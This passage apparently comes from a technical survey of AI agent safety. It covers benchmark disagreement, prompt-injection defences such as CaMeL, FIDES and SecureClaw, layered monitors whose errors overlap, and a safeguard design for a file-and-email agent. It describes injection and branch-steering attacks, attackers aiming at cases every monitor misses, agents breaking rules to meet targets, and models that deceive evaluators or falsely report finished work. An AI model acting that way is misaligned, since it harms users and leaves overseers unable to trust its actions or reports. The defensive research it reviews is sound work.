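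If safety were mainly a property of the model, models that did well on one safety benchmark should tend to do well on others. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks for agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. Higher scores are less safe:

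| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

To measure agreement they used Kendall's *W*. If *m* benchmarks each rank *n* models, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total, then without ties:

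W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

*W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. Li and colleagues found 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the eleven models with complete results, and concluded that the choice of benchmark can reverse a judgement about which model is safer.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them. The AgentDojo scores are also strange. The three models at 1.00 followed the attacker's instruction every time, yet never did so on InjecAgent, and Grok 4.20 was the safest model on AgentDojo and the least safe of the eleven on everything else. Li and colleagues attribute this to very capable models following all instructions, including planted ones, and note that the pattern held across most of AgentDojo's settings. An accidentally reversed scale would produce the same consistency.

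That possibility affects the result. Recalculating *W* from the published scores, with a correction for ties, gives 0.19, or 0.56 if the AgentDojo column is reversed. Random rankings would reach 0.56 only about once in 75 tries. But much of the agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe model on all four benchmarks, so the higher *W* would not show that the other models have a consistent order.

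The four benchmarks also differ more in the kind of risk they test than in level. Comparisons that keep the task the same and change the level are more informative, and Li and colleagues' survey of 40 benchmarks describes two. In SafeAgents, attacks from the same set of coding tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group with a central coordinator. In AgentLeak, which tests privacy in groups of agents, checking only the final outputs missed 41.7% of the violations because agents also leaked data in messages to each other. Gupta and colleagues' matched requests also showed a difference between levels, since models often made unsafe tool calls for requests they had refused in chat.

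A good score is therefore poor evidence about a level the benchmark didn't test, and existing benchmarks leave much untested. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in sandboxes, 16 judge single actions, and only three try to measure an agent's lasting tendencies. Li and colleagues found none that systematically tracked safety over extended use, and nobody had checked the scores against records of real incidents.

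### When "level mismatch" explains nothing

The diagnosis that a safeguard acts at the wrong level explains a failure only if it specifies the evidence the safeguard lacks. Investigators can then test the diagnosis by checking whether a suitable monitor makes fewer mistakes when it has that evidence. Otherwise, the same diagnosis could be made after any failure, because every harm is part of something larger that the safeguard could be said to have missed.

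The email about revenue of 4.2 million meets this standard because the missing evidence is the list of files the agent has read. The pyrotechnics question does not, because it needed only a better model. The self-harm flags in the Raine complaint don't meet it either, if the complaint's figures are right, because they needed a response.

The diagnosis can also be true but too vague to use. In the case of the spies who used Claude Code, it suggests monitoring the whole campaign. But even that wouldn't show whether the targets had agreed to a security test, so somebody would have to ask them.

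## Where to put safeguards, and what each place costs

An engineer who has found a mismatch can change what a monitor checks, let it see more, broaden the model's training, keep evidence for longer, or restrict what the agent can do and how its data can be used. Most real designs combine several of these options, whose drawbacks differ a lot.

Changing the question takes almost no work, so it makes sense to try it first. It accounted for most of the improvement in Pramod and colleagues' monitor on prompt injections. But an operator who also wants to find malicious users may need a second question.

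Checking the whole run takes more computing time and reduces privacy, because another model, and perhaps a reviewer, reads all of it. Engineers can often avoid most of this by giving the safeguard only the evidence it lacks. For example, a program that checks outgoing email needs the confidentiality labels of the files the agent has read, which are a few words long, but not the files themselves.

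Broader training adds no delay, stores nothing about users, and protects people who run the model without a monitor. However, it can't supply information the model lacks, and it makes failures rarer without eliminating them.

Stored evidence can be small. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma et al., 2026) describes GAAP, a system that logs each private item an agent discloses and who received it. Suppose an agent gives an airline the user's passport number, and a week later the user asks it to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. The log shows that the airline received the number, so the confirmation might contain it, and GAAP asks the user before forwarding it. The log also contains the disclosed values, so it needs protection too, and it can grow without limit.

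All these changes still leave some decisions to a model. Restrictions can hold even when the model is wrong, but they also block useful work.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

The best-known restrictive design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

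1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes the plan as a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. Other software runs the program. To extract the address, it gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value in the form of an email address.
3. The software tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and copies the tags to anything derived from that value. The address came from an email that anyone could have written, so it counts as untrusted.
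4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags. It always allows fetching email, but it allows sending only to a trusted recipient. Otherwise the software asks the user.

The planning model never reads the email, so an instruction hidden there can't add a step to the plan. Willison proposed separating the two models this way in 2023, but in that version an attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, which is the problem the tags deal with.

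Tags also address a level mismatch. The policy judges one call at a time, but each value has a tag that records the relevant part of its history. Two emails that say revenue was 4.2 million may have identical text, but only the one whose figure came from a confidential file has that file's tag. A note about lunch contains nothing from the file, so it can be sent, whereas Schneider's two-state machine would block it.

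### What CaMeL guarantees, and what it doesn't

If the software works as intended, text the agent reads can't change the steps in the plan, and no tool call that violates the policies will run. But someone has to write and maintain those policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving all of them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that the design trusts the user's request, even if a phishing message persuaded the user to paste it in.

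CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the content is true. A planted instruction can make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls CaMeL's policies "temporally local". Each policy checks one call and its inputs, so it has no natural place for a rule about the order of calls or about something that must happen later, such as notifying every participant after moving a meeting.

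The tracking also has gaps because CaMeL tags only the results of steps a program takes, and a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus*. This is the limit Schneider described, since the leak depends on what would have happened in another run. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that rules out such leaks. The proof doesn't rule out leaks through whether the program finishes or through exceptions the program openly declares.

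Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies off and on. Some attack runs didn't finish, so the totals vary.

| Model and policies | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
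| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped about 99% of the attacks without any policies. Adding the policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The policies may still be worthwhile because the attacks in the benchmark are fixed, while a real attacker who found one that worked could repeat it.

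The loss also depends on the particular policies. Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 54% of the tasks with MiMo-v2.5 under its strictest setting. In its normal setting, a plan can mark a piece of data as trusted, such as a bill the user has asked the agent to pay. With that option, the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had changed the file. Tracking can't prevent this, because the user's task required following the file.

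### Later designs and their costs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES shows the planning model only a variable name. If the plan depends on what the text says, a quarantined model can answer questions about it in a restricted form. A yes or no to "do these emails contain a meeting request?" gives an attacker one bit of influence, which is too little to hold an instruction.

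The table shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent does badly under policies because everything it does after reading one untrusted email counts as untrusted. FIDES recovers part of the loss by hiding untrusted text in variables, except in travel, where the policies allowed most actions anyway and GPT-4o made mistakes with the variables. Averaged over the four areas, task completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES, though a stronger model, o1, narrowed the gap. Costa and colleagues found no real successful attacks with the policies on, compared with 152 against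 the unprotected agent.

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) separate two dangers that a single check on outgoing actions would treat as one. An unauthorised email does harm when it is sent, but a secret is at risk once the agent has read it, since the agent can pass it to other agents or write it to memory. SecureClaw therefore gives the agent a reference number and a short summary in place of a sensitive document, and a separate program fetches the document when it carries out an approved action. The approval covers one exact request, so changing the recipient cancels it.

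With GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced successful AgentDojo attacks from 198 to 4 out of 629, but completed harmless tasks also fell from 68 to 59 out of 97. In a separate benchmark of leaks within groups of agents, SecureClaw reduced the share of cases with leaks from 94% to 3%. Faramesh, a rival system that controls actions, left the share at 94%, although it stopped every attack in a third benchmark. This is fairly direct evidence that checking actions as they leave a system doesn't protect the data inside it.

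GAAP blocked all seven kinds of disclosure attack that Stanley and colleagues tried on 20 tasks. It completed up to 10% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, cost 2.9 times as much to run and took 188 seconds per task instead of 28. It asked the user 1.5 questions per task when it saved earlier answers and 3.8 when it didn't. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so an attacker could still make the agent misuse data it is allowed to share.

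Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict, because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The plans contained 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unrestricted models. An attacker could still use a fake button to steer the agent into a branch that the plan allowed. A later design, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), completed 36 of 86 shared tasks, compared with 22 for the earlier system.

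Some of the added work is only preparation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that developers first had to document what every tool returns, because the planner writes its program before seeing any results. They have to do this only once for each set of tools.

### Safety as a contract around the model

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from August, argues that the software around a model should enforce safety, and that developers should stop treating safety as something training puts into the model. Under the "contract", the software blocks dangerous actions with sandboxes, permissions, filters and monitors, and accepts a task as finished only if there is proof that doesn't depend on the agent's word. A coding agent, for example, would have to supply a record of the tests it ran and their results.

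The proof requirement is the more original of the two parts. Of the 12 agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 recorded what tools returned, but only two required such proof before accepting the work. Most developers could probably add the requirement with little effort, since the records already exist.

Their main evidence for the other half is a survey of 52 publicly reported incidents from 2016 to January 2026. They judged that working safeguards around the model could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's goals.

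These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Ng and colleagues judged the incidents in hindsight and counted a safeguard if it could have worked, which is a generous standard for filters and monitors that miss things in practice. The survey contains no harmless runs, so it can't show how much ordinary work the same safeguards would have stopped. A rule that blocked every action would also have prevented most of the incidents. The survey also doesn't cover how many of the 52 incidents better training could have prevented. Training might also have prevented many of them, since Kutasov and colleagues' training removed nearly all of one Claude model's harmful choices in tests. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of causes.

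They also answer several objections. One is that a very capable model might get around external limits, which would make its own values essential. They reply that such a model could also deceive its developers during evaluation, so runtime checks would still matter. This is a good argument for relying on both the model's values and external checks, but a poor one for moving safety out of the model. The surrounding software also fails, as it did when test agents reached real companies in 2026.

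Another objection is that creative work has no test to pass. Ng and colleagues answer that the contract covers effects, so sending a poem requires proof but writing it doesn't. This answer doesn't cover harm done by words alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion.

### The case for narrow checks

Some harms fit in one message, such as complete instructions for a weapon or a command that deletes a company's main database. A check on that one message can act before the harm happens. It doesn't require the company to store any history, and a simple rule can run on the user's own computer at almost no cost. When the rule makes a mistake, somebody can read it and see why.

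Simple rules can also be surprisingly accurate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 text-pattern rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Each check was applied to one action at a time. The rules missed 13.4% of the bad actions, and two of the judges missed 10.5% each. But the developers had tuned the rules on some of this data. On a separate set about cloud computing, which the rules weren't written for, they missed 46 of 87 bad actions.

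A narrow rule is worth having when someone can describe in advance what the harm looks like. It doesn't help with the revenue figure, because there is no sign of the harm in the text.

### Why a second layer may add little

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both are blind to the same attacks, they jointly miss 10%, and the second adds nothing. With a correlation of φ between their errors, the general result is:

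P(both miss) = 0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09φ

A correlation of 0.4 gives 4.6%, more than four times the figure for independent errors. Yang's results include a pair close to each case:

| Pair | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The errors of judges from different companies overlapped almost as much as those of judges from the same company. Some actions are hard for every judge, which explains between 32% and 62% of the overlap by Yang's estimates, depending on how difficulty is measured. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar finding from software engineering. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

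A layer's own score is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang added rules for cloud computing to the text patterns, their misses fell by a fifth, but they caught no more of the bad actions that a group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of bad actions alone, did catch a few of the ones the judges had let through. A company choosing a new layer should test it on the cases its current layers miss.

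Seven joint misses are too few to establish that patterns and judges err independently, and nobody was trying to evade them. An attacker who knew both could target cases that both miss. The overlap gets harder to measure as safeguards improve, because a safeguard that never fails in testing provides no failures to compare, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes.

False alarms also add up, because any layer can stop an action. Two layers that each wrongly stop 5% of harmless actions will together stop between 5% and 10% of them. Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if the person responds. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of bad actions if a request for human review counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't.

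### A design for the file-and-email agent

Suppose a company wants its agent to write reports from confidential files and email the reports without leaking the files. The company has already done a hazard analysis that lists the ways this could go wrong.

The design centres on a label on each file that lists who may receive its contents. When the agent combines files, it follows a rule that Costa and colleagues describe and labels the result with only the people who appear on every file's list. If the sales file may go to Ana, Ben and Chen, and the budget to Ben, Chen and Dana, a report that draws on both may go only to Ben and Chen. The planning model sees the user's request and the file names, and a quarantined model reads the files and writes the report.

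| Failure | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails confidential figures to an outsider by mistake | A check of the labels before each send | Somebody gave the file the wrong label |
| A file contains a planted instruction to send it elsewhere | The planning model never reads files, and recipients must come from the user or the address book | The instruction distorts the report itself |
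| The agent saves figures now and emails them next month | Labels that stay with saved copies, and a log of disclosures | Someone makes a copy outside the system |
| The recipient changes after approval | Approval of one exact email | The person approves the wrong email |
| The figures leave through a calendar entry or website | The same label check on every tool, and no other network access | There is a route nobody knew about |
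| A password sits in a file with the wrong label | Text patterns that scan outgoing mail | The secret has no recognisable form |
| The agent does something odd that the labels allow, such as sending Ben 400 reports | A monitor that sees the run and judges the next action | The monitor misjudges a hard case |
| The agent says it sent a report but didn't | A record from the mail server | The report arrived but is wrong |

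The company uses only one language-model monitor, because a second would probably miss many of the same cases. The labels and the text patterns work differently from the monitor and from each other, so the three are less likely to fail on the same cases. Training the model to respect the limits and stating those limits in its instructions both reduce how often these safeguards are needed.

When a check stops an email, the agent saves it as a draft, and a named person decides what happens to it. That person's time may be the tightest limit. If the system asked questions as often as GAAP does, 200 tasks a day would produce about 300 questions, and anyone answering that many would soon approve them by habit. The company can reduce the number by saving answers for reuse and by labelling the most-used files carefully. It should also expect that the agent will be unable to complete some tasks,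 especially any that tell it to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

The company could set all this out in a *safety case*, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The main claim would be only that no email takes labelled contents to someone outside the label. The evidence would include tests of the label check and an audit of the labels. The company would have to repeat the tests of the monitor whenever its model changed.

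Some leaks remain even if every part works. An employee who may see the files can have the agent send them to a permitted recipient, who then passes them on. The labeling also relies on the assumption that a combination is no more sensitive than its parts. If Ben may see two tables that are each harmless alone, the rule lets him receive both, even if together they reveal a private fact, as in Patil and colleagues' experiment. The company could add a rule for each dangerous combination, but only for those it anticipates.
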